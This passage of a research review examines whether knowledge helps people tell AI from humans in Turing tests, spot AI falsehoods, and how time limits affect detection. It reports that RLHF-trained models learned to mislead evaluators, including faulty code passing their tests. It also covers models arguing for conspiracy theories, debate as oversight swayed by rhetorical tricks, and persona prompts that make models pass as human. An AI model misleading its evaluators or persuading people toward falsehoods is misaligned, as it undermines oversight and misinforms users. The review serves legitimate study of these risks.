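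Nobody in Milička and colleagues' experiment held a conversation, and 17 pairs is little practice. A judge in a chat would also have to learn which questions to ask, and that might take longer or help more.

### Sharing a language with the witness

Judges in the Finnish study *Cultural Competence in Context* performed at chance, contrary to its registered prediction that they would do better. Finnish had seemed likely to give them an advantage because models have seen much less Finnish than English, and everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written language. The 36 judges came from a participant database at Tampere University. Of the 66 people who signed up, 83% used language models at least monthly. Each judge sent questions to another participant and to ChatGPT 5.2, and compared the two answers each time. Games had no time limit and took 30 to 100 minutes.

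Knowing Finnish made the judges worse at telling an AI from a person. They explained their choice after each question, and *Cultural Competence in Context* sorts these explanations by the kind of clue the judges cited. As before, a score of zero means chance-level performance.

| Main clue | Rounds | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Language, such as slang, grammar or typos | 58 | −0.35 |
| Signs of a personal self, such as memories or tastes | 73 | 0.14 |
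| Known limits and habits of language models | 24 | 0.29 |

In 23 rounds, judges cited colloquial language as a reason for thinking a respondent was human. They were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided 6 times. The model had written its own persona prompt, which called for everyday expressions and incomplete sentences, and its colloquial Finnish was good enough to be mistaken for a person's. The two researchers who sorted the rounds disagreed at first on 39% of them, so the sorting is rough, but the gap between 2 right and 15 wrong doesn't depend on borderline cases.

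In older versions of this game, a human pretended to belong to another's social group, and language was the most reliable clue. Human outsiders struggle with local speech, and judges seem to have expected the machine to struggle too. The Finnish researchers conclude that judges need both insider knowledge and AI literacy, meaning a realistic idea of what current systems can do. That fits their data, but they had not linked the questionnaire on AI use to the games, so they couldn't test it directly by checking whether daily AI users made this mistake less often.

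Informality misled people in the Finnish chats, the articles by o1-pro, and the San Diego games. In San Diego, the model's persona prompt included instructions to use slang and skip full stops. A judge who treats slang as proof of a human can do worse than chance.

Topic knowledge may help judges more when it concerns experience. The Finnish researchers cite an earlier test with rock climbers in which a model got the slang and facts right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Milička and colleagues cite a study of teachers reading essays by learners of English. Experienced teachers were slightly better than novices at telling whether a good essay came from a learner or an AI, but they couldn't tell with weak essays, apparently because they didn't expect an AI to write badly on purpose.

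Another drawback of testing local knowledge is that it exposes an AI only if the human witness is a local, because questions about a place separate people who know it from everyone else. In *A Turing Test for "Localness"* (2025), people chatted with partners who might be locals, outsiders or language models. The judges could recognise locals and usually judged the models to be non-local, but they judged human outsiders in much the same way and were poor at telling humans from models.

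### Knowing the person

The judges in the Personal Imitation Game by Wellyanto et al. were 20 friends and colleagues of the man the AI imitated, and had known him for between 2 and 13 years. Most also had technical backgrounds, including seven software engineers and six PhD students. Even so, they didn't clearly do better than chance at telling him from the system, which ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 Google model.

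The rules kept judges from using much of what they knew about their friends. Players had ten minutes to discuss an assigned problem, such as how to get a baby elephant off a skyscraper, and could be disqualified for asking personal questions unrelated to it. A question like "What did I give you for your birthday?" would have quickly identified the real friend in most rounds. Judges instead had to rely mainly on style and personality, and people aren't very good at recognizing friends this way even when no AI is involved. In 30 rounds among groups of three friends, all human, judges picked the right friend 17 times.

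The judges also didn't know that one player was an AI, so they had less reason to use any familiarity they had with AI output. They were trying to recognise their friend, and when Wellyanto and colleagues asked afterwards whether any player could have been a machine, 6 of the 20 said they had suspected it.

Friends who identified the AI often did so because it exaggerated the habits of the man it was imitating. It used too many emojis, repeated his pet phrases and used one of them too early in the conversation. It also failed to push back when insulted, as he would have. One judge recognised the real man from a mention of New Orleans, where they had travelled together. The AI was given the same exchange but didn't follow up on it. But five of the seven judges who picked the AI over their friend gave his writing style as a reason.

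It is unclear whether judges do better when they are closer friends with the target. Closeness gives a judge more information to use, but in the all-human rounds it also helped the impostor. The group with the strongest ties got every round wrong, while the two next closest groups got every round right. Across all 30 rounds, judges did somewhat worse when the impostor was closer to the target than the judge was (a correlation of −0.27), but the margin of error includes zero. A sample this small was likely to detect only a correlation of about 0.5 or stronger.

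### From self-rated knowledge to tested skill

Jones and Bergen's survey, sometimes the only evidence available on experts in live tests, found no effect of expertise. Hager and colleagues repeat this null result when they describe the games. Tested experts might still do better, for several reasons.

Nobody judged more than four games, so luck accounts for most of the difference between one judge's score and another's. Suppose that judges' true accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 10 points. With four games each and accuracy near 50%, luck adds a standard deviation of 25 points. If knowledge and true accuracy had a correlation of 0.5, the correlation in the data would be only

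0.5 × 0.10/√(0.10² + 0.25²) ≈ 0.19.

With 126 and 158 judges, an effect of that size would reach significance in at least one group more than four times out of five, so the survey is fair evidence against a strong link. But a true correlation of 0.25 would shrink to about 0.09, and about two times out of three neither group would show a significant result. Errors in people's ratings of their own knowledge would shrink the correlation further.

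The survey questions may also have measured the wrong thing. One of the four non-experts in Russell and colleagues' study used ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama every day, but not for writing, and did no better than the others. On a question about how often people use chatbots, this reader would score as high as the best experts. Someone can also know how a language model works without knowing how its writing sounds.

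Finally, we can't infer from a trend among lay people how well rare, highly skilled people would do. Russell and colleagues found their experts by testing candidates, and rejected most of those with the right background. A random sample of students might include one or two such experts, but four games would be too few to identify them. Jones and Bergen suggest recruiting experts in AI or psychology to see whether anyone can reliably tell people from AI.

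This skill might not carry over from articles to chats. Russell and colleagues' experts relied on overused words, formulaic sentences, invented quotations and tidy endings. The San Diego persona prompt told the model to keep most replies under five words, which leaves little room for these signs. The San Diego transcripts must still contain some evidence, since GPTZero could usually identify the AI's. But a person may not be able to see the statistical patterns GPTZero relies on, especially while thinking up the next question.

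No published live test seems to have compared judges of proven skill with lay judges on a recent model. The closest results rely on participants' own reports of their experience with AI. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), which tested AI systems that hold spoken conversations, the participants most experienced with AI were right 78.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the least familiar. Younger people also did better, so some of the gap may be due to age. None of the systems passed, so there were still flaws for an experienced listener to notice. In *AI or Human?*, familiarity with chatbots raised accuracy slightly, but people overall did no better than chance. Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026), in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, asked participants about their experience with AI before three-minute group chats, but 17 people are too few to compare by level of experience.

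A proper comparison would select experts by their score on one set of conversations and test them on another. Experts and lay judges would need to talk to the same human witnesses, because the students in San Diego may have done better as judges because their witnesses were fellow students. Each judge would also need to play many more than four games.

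## Whether knowledge protects people from false or one-sided arguments

Someone who knows they are talking to an AI can still believe the false things it tells them. Judging whether a claim is true is a separate task from judging who made it. Psychologists studied the first task with human liars for decades before anyone studied it with AI.

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges, who tried to tell lies from truths in real time without training or special aids. On average, the judges were right 54% of the time, recognising 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies. With "truthful" in place of "human", the formulas used earlier give a d′ of about 0.20 and a c of −0.18, so the judges could barely tell lies from truths and tended to judge statements truthful.

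Because of that leaning, accuracy depends on what share of the statements are lies. The same judges would score about 60% if nine statements in ten were true and 48% if nine in ten were lies. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025), a reanalysis of the same data, examines the effects of using an even mix of truths and lies, as nearly all these experiments do.

People who detect lies for a living don't seem to be better at it than lay people. Across 20 comparisons, Bond and DePaulo found almost no difference in accuracy between the two groups (the experts were worse by 0.03 standard deviations). In another meta-analysis from 2006, Aamodt and Custer found that professionals such as police officers were 55.5% accurate and lay people 54.2%, and that accuracy didn't rise with experience.

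Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, concluded that people miss lies mainly because the signs of lying are weak, rather than because they look for the wrong signs. They also found that people strongly associate lying with seeming incompetent, with a correlation of 0.59. If people judge chatbots the same way, a fluent model has an advantage because it seldom seems incompetent, even when it is wrong.

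An AI's lack of a face probably matters less than one might expect, since Bond and DePaulo found that people judge lies they can hear more accurately than lies they can only see. They also found that people tend to regard the person they are talking to as honest. The bigger difference is that people can often check an AI's claims. A judge watching a stranger describe their feelings has little to go on except the stranger's manner, but a judge can look up a claim about physics or run a program. Knowing the subject should therefore help people judge an AI's claims more than experience with liars does.

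A judge can also reject a false claim without knowing the AI's intentions, which people seem to be bad at judging. In a study by Jones and colleagues, a model followed instructions to mislead participants. When told after each conversation that the model had been wrong, the participants rated honest error and deliberate deception as almost equally likely explanations (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7).

### Checking an answer against the clock

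*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model more accurate or only more convincing. RLHF trains a model to produce answers that people approve of, usually with software that predicts their approval. The study gave people the means to check an AI's work but little time to do it.

The researchers hired 35 experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge answers to questions about long passages. Each reader saw the passage, two possible answers, and the model's choice and its argument for it, and had three minutes to decide. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students judged programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could write and run their own tests. Judges earned more money for correct verdicts.

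| Task and source of the training signal | Wrong outputs judged correct, before → after training | All verdicts that were wrong, before → after | Change in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 41% → 65% | 43% → 59% | +6.0 points |
| Reading, general user preferences | 47% → 70% | 41% → 48% | +9.4 points |
| Programming, two simple tests | 30% → 48% | 31% → 46% | +14.3 points |

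The models' accuracy barely changed, but evaluators became worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones, rather than just readier to approve everything. Assuming the number of correct outputs stayed the same, the changes in approvals and errors show which outputs received the extra approvals. For programs, approvals of faulty ones rose by about 14 points as a share of all programs, while approvals of correct ones didn't rise. In the first reading task, approvals of correct answers fell by about 5 points.

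The programmers used their expertise, spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's and writing slightly more tests. But the trained model's faulty programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote, while the untrained model's usually failed the first. In one example, the evaluator accepted the trained model's program even though it passed only 27% of the full official tests, compared with 58% for the untrained model's.

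The training signal helps explain this. Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available because evaluators in a pilot had written only a few simple tests. The model therefore learned to pass the kind of check these experts used. A different check, such as reading through the code's logic, might have caught more errors, although the trained model's code was also harder to read.

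Wen and colleagues didn't compare evaluators of different ability, so their results can't show how novices would have done. They also used models with about seven billion parameters, which was small even for 2024.

### Adding an opponent

A judge who can't find the flaw in an argument may recognise it when someone else points it out. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei therefore proposed debate as a way to supervise AI. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person picks the winner. They hoped that false claims would be harder to defend than true ones.

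Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested this with questions from the same collection of passages that Wen and colleagues used. Only the debaters could see the passage, so judges had to rely on the arguments and on quotations that software had matched against the text. Khan and colleagues began with 30 judges and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their verdicts.

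These judges were right 60% of the time without help, 78% with a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time, and 88% with a debate. In earlier research, readers with the full text scored 89% on questions of this type. The judges' accuracy was no different when they could question the debaters.

Wen and colleagues' readers had the passage but got more than 40% of verdicts wrong, even before the model's extra training. Khan and colleagues' debate judges had no passage but also no time limit, and they got 12% wrong. Having the source is not enough without time to use it, though the gap between the two studies has several possible causes because the models and judges also differed.

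Later studies gave judges fewer ways to check claims and considered their existing beliefs. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used claims about COVID-19 and compared people with mainstream and sceptical beliefs about the disease. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) covered ten little-known scientific and technological developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater or adviser. About half the judges started with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a false one.

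| Judges | With a single adviser | With a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream beliefs | 63% → 56% | 64% → 71% |
| Carro and colleagues | 51% → 49% | 41% → 58% |

In all three studies, debate worked better than a single adviser, but the later gains are less impressive. Carro and colleagues' debate judges began below chance, which left them more room to improve. The published percentages fit a group of 92, so the final 58% has a margin of error of about ten points and isn't clearly better than guessing. Carro and colleagues also cite work suggesting that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at recognising correct answers.

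Rahman and colleagues' results with a single adviser show why a correct starting belief offers limited protection. When the adviser disagreed with mainstream judges, the judges' accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6%. They may not have been especially gullible, because a judge who is right about two times in three hears a false argument in about two of every three disagreements. If these judges had given in 42% of the time, whether the adviser was right or wrong, their accuracy would have fallen by about this much. Sceptical judges did about equally well with an adviser and with a debate.

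*Confirmation bias* (2025) tested a way to get both sides of a question from a single AI system. Some participants had to consider the system's arguments for each of the two possible answers before questioning it freely. The paper concluded that it is hard to give useful help to people who can already see the output of a system that is usually right.

Debaters can also win by exploiting the judge's biases. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, showed 369 paid participants one debate each about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 points on average, whether that side accused the real culprit or an innocent suspect. Liu and colleagues had first tested the tricks on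 AI judges and kept only those that swayed at least one, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of rhetoric in general.

The 88 participants who correctly named the manipulating side had voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Recognising the manipulation may not have protected them, though, because Liu and colleagues asked about bias only after the verdict, and people may be readier to see bias in a side they have already rejected. The order of speakers made a larger difference than the manipulation did. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

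### Moving belief in either direction

A debate lets the judge hear objections, but in most chats with an AI, people hear only what the AI tells them. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), the current version of the conspiracy study mentioned earlier, measured how far such a conversation can move people towards a false belief as well as away from one.

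Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about, which they had to rate between 25 and 75 on a 0–100 scale of truth to take part. An AI then argued for or against the theory in a conversation where the participant could send up to ten messages. Fact-checking software classified about nine in ten of the theories as false.

| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
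|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

With the first two versions of GPT-4o, the difference between arguing for the theories and arguing against them was small enough to be due to chance. However, arguments against the theories were more likely to produce large changes. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard arguments against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. A newer model, GPT-5.2, mostly refused to promote the theories and usually argued against them instead, so belief fell by 14 points even among people it was told to convince.

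Participants didn't seem to notice when an argument was misleading. In the first experiment, they rated arguments for conspiracies as stronger than arguments against them (4.1 versus 3.8 out of 5) and said they learned more new information from the arguments for conspiracies.

Checking individual facts would have given only partial protection. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use accurate arguments, the share of clearly false claims in its case for the conspiracy fell from 23% to 6%, but belief still rose. Even in the most accurate quarter of the conversations with standard GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.5 points. The model could select suggestive facts and leave out their context, and a person would need to know that context to resist the argument.

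After the conversation, Costello and colleagues told people who had heard the case for a conspiracy that the AI might have used false information. An AI then rebutted the false claims in a second conversation. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. With standard GPT-4o, it ended 3.2 points below its starting level. Beliefs that an AI has induced can therefore be reversed, at least within the same session and when people are told the AI may have misled them. Because belief ended below its starting level, the correction must have worked partly as a new argument against the theory.

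People can come to believe a claim more strongly without being ready to repeat it in public. In the fourth experiment, the percentage of people willing to share a post supporting their theory fell by 24 points after an AI had argued against it. It rose by about 9 points after Claude or Grok had argued for it, but that rise could be chance.

None of the four experiments tested what participants knew about their theory. The closest measure is education. Costello and colleagues estimated each person's "swing", which is how far they would be expected to move towards the theory if the AI argued for it, plus how far they would be expected to move away if the AI argued against it. The swing averaged about 18 points in the quarter of people who were hardest to move and 39 in the quarter who were easiest. More education reduced the swing by 1.6 points and frequent use of AI reduced it by 4.2, while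 trust in AI increased it by 5.4.

Educated people and frequent AI users would show the same smaller swing if they had ignored good corrections as readily as bad arguments, so the result doesn't mean they were better at spotting falsehoods.

### Firm opinions and good checks

People who know a lot about a subject often have firm opinions about it, and firm opinions change less in response to an argument, even when nobody finds a flaw in it. Suppose three people hear the same argument for a claim, and each thinks they would be three times as likely to hear it if the claim were true as if it were false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, multiplies each person's prior odds by three. Someone who thought the claim was 50% likely to be true moves up 25 points, to 75%; someone at 10% moves up 15 points, to 25%; and someone at 2% moves up about 4 points, to about 6%.

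Including true arguments in a test helps show whether people resist persuasion because they hold firm opinions or because they can check what they are told. People who rely on a firm opinion will resist true and false arguments alike, while people who can check the arguments will mainly resist the false ones. Jones and colleagues had the data for this comparison because their AI sometimes argued for the truth with people who were wrong and sometimes for a falsehood with people who were right. They pooled suitable conversations from four experiments and estimated how often people gave in, based on their initial confidence.

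| Confidence beforehand | Gave in to a true argument | Gave in to a false argument | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 82% | 0.04 | −0.93 |
| 90% | 77% | 60% | 0.49 | −0.50 |

The last two columns count giving in as judging the AI's claim true. People with middling confidence accepted almost any claim. Confident people were less inclined to accept claims, as the firm-opinion account predicts, but they were also better at telling true claims from false ones, which that account can't explain. Confidence helped people who were right much more than people who were wrong, presumably because people who are right are more likely to have good reasons to test an argument against.

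Another comparison, from the third experiment, points the same way. Some participants got only a hint naming an answer, with no argument. Among people who received no feedback, those who heard the AI argue for an answer accepted 81% of the true answers and 48% of the false ones, while those given only a hint accepted 25% of the true answers and 32% of the false ones. People seem to have needed the argument to recognise which answers were false. Some of the difference arose because the AI occasionally abandoned a false position under questioning. But when Jones and colleagues excluded those conversations, the link between confidence and the advantage of truth became slightly stronger.

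Confidence was a poor sign of knowledge, since 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Participants' ratings of their own expertise in physics, logic and probability predicted more accurate answers before the conversations, but not greater resistance to persuasion. Only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", so this is weak evidence about real experts. The test also combined resistance to true and false arguments, so it could have missed a benefit if people with more expertise rejected more false arguments but accepted more true ones. Need for cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much people enjoy effortful thinking, did predict resistance. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 3.9-point lower chance of giving in.

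General knowledge doesn't seem to protect people in politics either. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that people who follow a wider range of news, or know more about language models, were not detectably harder for a model to influence. Political opinions can't be scored as right or wrong, so even a clear difference wouldn't have shown who was better at detecting falsehoods.

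People can also notice a problem and fail to act on it. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, participants who had just seen their assistant get all four questions wrong rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for an assistant that had always been right. On the fifth question, which they felt unsure about, 61% of the participants with the unreliable assistant still took its advice.

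## How the time limit changes tests of passing as human

A judge who can't tell a person from an AI after five minutes might be able to after fifteen. *A Rigorous Turing Test*, from the University of Canterbury, suggests that short time limits may explain why other studies have reported AI systems passing. To check for such an effect, Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, repeated their three-party test with a fifteen-minute limit, and both language models in it passed.

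The two tests differed in much more than time. Even their lengths can be compared by minutes allowed, minutes used or messages exchanged.

### Minutes allowed, minutes used and messages exchanged

The shortest limit was two minutes, in an online game that more than 1.5 million people played in its first month. Jannai, Meron and colleagues (2023), in *Human or Not?*, paired each player with a stranger or a bot. Players had 20 seconds to write each message and could use at most 100 characters. Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, ran an earlier two-party test with a limit of five minutes and 300 characters per message.

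| Test | Minutes allowed | Minutes used | Messages per conversation, both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Human or Not?*, two-party | 2 | 2 | usually 8–10 |
| Jones and Bergen 2023, two-party | 5 | 3.3 (mean) | 9 (mean) |
| Jones and Bergen 2026, three-party | 5 | 4.2 (median) | 8 (median) |
| Jones and Bergen 2026, longer repeat | 15 | 15 | 22 (median) |

The two-minute chats had as many messages as the five-minute ones but much less text. Ten messages of 100 characters come to about 200 words at most, while conversations in the 2023 test averaged 323 words.

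Jones and Bergen report a median of eight messages in the five-minute three-party games. This is almost certainly the count for each witness rather than for both together, because they report 22 messages per conversation in the fifteen-minute games and call this nearly three times as many. A typical judge in the shorter games therefore sent each witness about four messages and read about four replies from each before deciding.

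An instant reply would give an AI away, so researchers delay its messages, which limits how many questions a judge can ask. In their 2023 test, Jones and Bergen used a delay of 1 second plus 0.3 seconds per character, plus a small random amount. At that rate, a 100-character reply takes about 32 seconds to arrive and a 20-character reply about 8. Under the same time limit, a judge can therefore ask more questions of an AI with a terse persona than of a talkative one. The Canterbury researchers mention the risk of a chatbot "stealing time" by writing long replies that leave the judge less time for questions.

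Many judges stop before the time limit. In the 2023 test, 32% of games ended in under two minutes and only 30% lasted the full five minutes. A higher limit could directly lengthen only those full-length games. In the fifteen-minute games, Jones and Bergen didn't let judges finish early, so every game lasted the full fifteen minutes.

People who came to a university for a single game took longer. *A Rigorous Turing Test* set no time limit, and its judges questioned GPT-4-Turbo and a human for an average of 14 minutes (median 12). Only four games ended within five minutes. A 14-minute limit would have cut off about four in ten of the games against the AI.

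### What another exchange is worth

A simple model gives an idea of how much extra time should help. Suppose each exchange leaves the judge with an impression of how human the witness seems, and impressions of humans are higher than impressions of AIs by 0.2 standard deviations on average. The judge adds these impressions up. After n exchanges with each witness, the human's total is ahead by 0.2n on average. If the impressions are independent, chance variation partly cancels out, and the standard deviation of each total grows only to √n. Dividing one by the other gives

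d′ = 0.2n/√n = 0.2√n.

Sensitivity (d′) therefore grows with the square root of the number of exchanges. Accuracy in a three-party test is Φ(d′/√2). Four exchanges with each witness give a d′ of 0.4 and 61% accuracy, while twelve give a d′ of 0.69 and 69% accuracy.

In practice, the impressions probably aren't independent. A witness who uses slang in the first message tends to use it in the tenth, and by then the judge learns little from it. If any two impressions of the same witness have a correlation of r, the formula becomes

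d′ = 0.2√n/√(1 + (n − 1)r).

Even a modest correlation removes most of the benefit of a longer conversation. With r = 0.2, accuracy levels off at about 62% no matter how long the conversation lasts.

More time can also make judges less accurate. If they treat slang as a sign of a human and the AI uses more slang than the human does, each exchange counts for −0.2 instead of 0.2. The mistaken impression then grows with each exchange, as a correct one would.

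| Exchanges with each witness | Helpful, independent cues | Helpful cues, correlation 0.2 | Misleading, independent cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61% | 59% | 39% |
| 12 | 69% | 61% | 31% |
| 50 | 84% | 62% | 16% |

Judges rely on misleading cues. Players of *Human or Not?* recognised bots 60% of the time overall, but only 54.7% of the time in 26,000 conversations that included a comment about spelling. Jannai and colleagues suspect that players took spelling mistakes as proof of a human, although some bots had instructions to make them. In the 2023 test, judges often cited informal tone when they mistook an AI for a human, but rarely when they correctly identified a human.

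The topics judges raise in the extra minutes also matter. In *Human or Not?*, players who asked about personal opinions, relationships or religion recognised bots at almost exactly the usual 60% rate. In 2,500 conversations about geopolitical conflicts, the rate was 68%. Players chose their own topics, so those who raised geopolitics may already have been better judges. Still, ten more minutes of questions about someone's opinions may do very little to help judges recognise bots.

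### Five minutes against fifteen

For the longer repeat of the five-minute test, Jones and Bergen recruited 205 people from Prolific, which had also supplied the online workers for the original. After exclusions, 396 games remained. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt instead. Both versions included ELIZA and LLaMA-3.1-405B with the persona prompt.

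| AI witness | Win rate at 5 minutes, online workers | Win rate at 15 minutes, online workers |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-405B, persona prompt | 65% (90 of 139) | 56% (84 of 151) |
| ELIZA | 27% (20 of 73) | 17% (16 of 95) |
| GPT-4.5 (5 min) or GPT-5 (15 min), persona prompt | 76% (111 of 147) | 59% (89 of 150) |

The LLaMA row is the closest thing to a like-for-like comparison, with the same model, the same persona and the same source of judges. Its win rate fell by 9.1 points. If the true win rate had been the same both times, samples of this size would produce differences with a standard error of

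√(0.60 × 0.40 × (1/139 + 1/151)) ≈ 0.058,

or 5.8 points, where 0.60 is the win rate over both sets of games. The drop is 1.6 standard errors, and chance alone would produce one at least this large, in either direction, about one time in nine. The data are compatible with anything from a 20-point fall to a 2-point rise, so the LLaMA result alone doesn't establish that time matters. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true drop of this size, researchers would need about 450 games at each time limit.

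ELIZA's win rate fell by a similar amount, 10.6 points, also about 1.6 standard errors. The precision-weighted average of the two falls is 9.8 points, with a standard error of 4.3. That is 2.3 standard errors, more than sampling error would usually produce, so the judges in the longer games do seem to have been better.

The extra time may not have caused the improvement, because Jones and Bergen didn't assign people to a time limit at random, and the later group may have known more about AI. People also judged four rounds in the five-minute games but only two in the fifteen-minute games. This difference probably doesn't explain the improvement, because the online workers in the five-minute games grew more accurate over the session, so fewer rounds should have put the fifteen-minute judges at a disadvantage.

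A simple model in which judges collect more of the same cues over time fits the ELIZA results well. Judges were right 73% of the time at five minutes, and 2.75 times as many messages should have raised that to 84%, close to the actual 83%. LLaMA's persona fooled judges so often at five minutes that their d′ was negative, about −0.5. More of the same misleading cues should have raised LLaMA's win rate from 65% to about 73%, but it fell to 56%, more than two standard errors below that prediction. Something in the later messages apparently worked against the judges' first impressions, such as a contradiction or a persona that became less convincing.

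Even so, the fifteen-minute judges picked the human in only 44% of games against LLaMA and 41% against GPT-5. More time seems to have raised judges' accuracy from well below chance to slightly below it. Jones and Bergen count both models as passing because neither model's win rate was significantly below 50%. GPT-5's win rate was significantly above 50%, though only barely, after a correction for multiple tests.

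The 16-point gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 is well beyond sampling error, but GPT-5 also played longer games, which may account for part of the gap. If the longer games lowered GPT-5's score as much as LLaMA's, the difference between the models would account for 7 points, which is less than one standard error.

### Two minutes, seven minutes and no limit

Studies by other teams cover a wider range of time limits. Restrepo Echavarría ran ten three-party games against ChatGPT-4 with a limit of seven minutes, and the judges identified the AI in nine. The judges chatted with the two witnesses one after the other on WhatsApp, and Giunti (2025), in *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test*, points out that it is unclear whether they had seven minutes for each or for both together.

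| Test | Time limit | AI witness | How often judges recognised the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Human or Not?*, two-party | 2 minutes | Several models, many personas | 60% |
| Jones and Bergen 2023, two-party | 5 minutes | GPT-4, best prompt | 50% |
| Restrepo Echavarría, three-party | 7 minutes | ChatGPT-4 | 90% (9 of 10) |
| Jones and Bergen 2026, three-party | 15 minutes | GPT-5, persona prompt | 41% (61 of 150) |
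| *A Rigorous Turing Test*, three-party | None | GPT-4-Turbo | 97% (36 of 37) |

The recognition rates go up and down as the time limit grows. The last row is based on 36 correct verdicts out of 37 in the AI game, which the abstract and statistical models of *A Rigorous Turing Test* show to be the right figure. One paragraph of the paper's results swaps it with the figure for the study's other game, in which a man pretended to be a woman and judges were right 16 times out of 37.

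Prompts alone can produce differences as large as most of those in the table. In the 2023 test, GPT-4 passed as human in 6% to 50% of games depending on its prompt, although the time limit and pool of judges were the same. The 6% figure comes from 18 games, but two prompts with hundreds of games each differed by 19 points (31% and 50%).

In Canterbury, GPT-4-Turbo was prompted to pose as a student at the university and answer in up to two sentences, with an odd combination of formal language and frequent grammatical errors. The successful San Diego persona was casual and brief. Without that persona, even GPT-4o, which is newer than GPT-4-Turbo, won only about a fifth of its five-minute games. GPT-4-Turbo might therefore have done badly in Canterbury even with a five-minute limit.

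Restrepo Echavarría's judges said they recognised ChatGPT-4 because it answered more intelligently than the human, a reason that also has little to do with time. A persona prompt telling it to feign ignorance might have removed that clue.

The judges and human witnesses also differed between studies. In Canterbury, they came from the same university and averaged 22 years old in the games against the AI, so judges could draw on a background they shared with the human witness. The researchers excluded computer scientists and philosophers from these games because Turing had said that judges should not be experts on machines. Anyone could join the 2023 test through social media, and people who said they knew more about language models were more accurate.

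Each human player in *Human or Not?* was both judge and witness, and many pretended to be bots. Players recognised 73% of the humans and 60% of the bots, a d′ of about 0.87. That is higher than the 0.42 for GPT-4's best prompt in the 2023 test, although the 2023 judges had more than twice as long. The bots in *Human or Not?* ran on several models and played many different characters, so we can't conclude from this comparison that judges do better with less time.

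Jones and Bergen gave GPT-4 a published prompt from *Human or Not?*, and it passed as human in 21% of 43 five-minute games. The bots in *Human or Not?* together passed in 40% of their two-minute games. The three extra minutes might explain the lower rate, but the prompt might also have been worse than average, or GPT-4 less convincing than the other models.

The Canterbury researchers argue that claims of passing are premature because of the time limit and other departures from Turing's instructions. They also suggest that their result may extend to other language models because progress has been incremental. The fifteen-minute games are evidence against both points. The typical Canterbury judge needed about 12 minutes to identify GPT-4-Turbo, and 15 minutes would have been enough for more than half of the judges. San Diego's online judges spent 15 minutes on LLaMA or GPT-5 and still did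 no better than guessing, so the time limit alone can't explain the difference between 97% and 41%.

The researchers point out that win rates were closer to 50% in the fifteen-minute games than in the five-minute games, and ask whether still longer games would change the outcome. That remains possible, and in the 2026 paper Jones and Bergen suggest tests of an hour or more.

The argument over time limits is partly about what Turing meant. Giunti reads Turing's five minutes as a maximum, while the Canterbury researchers say he never set a duration for the game. Settling this would help decide which study followed Turing most closely, but it wouldn't show how much judges gain from extra time.

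### Judges who stop when they feel sure

In the Canterbury study, judges were not significantly more or less accurate in longer games than in shorter ones. This result seems to conflict with the researchers' suggestion that short time limits explain other studies' results. But it is weak evidence that time makes no difference, because the judges decided when to stop.

Suppose judges stop as soon as they are 90% sure, and their confidence is accurate. Some reach that point after five minutes and others after twenty-five. Both groups are right 90% of the time, so a game's length doesn't predict accuracy. But a five-minute limit would lower overall accuracy, because the slower judges would have to decide before they were 90% sure.

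If some games are harder than others, judges can even be less accurate in longer games, because they stop early when they spot an obvious chatbot and keep going when they can't decide. This may have happened with ELIZA in the five-minute three-party games, where judges could also finish early and were less accurate in longer games. Against LLaMA, judges were more accurate in longer games, perhaps because some fell for the persona quickly and stopped. Across all the AI witnesses, the relationship between game length and accuracy was slightly positive but not significant. Since each judge chose how long to talk, none of these patterns measures the effect of giving people more time.

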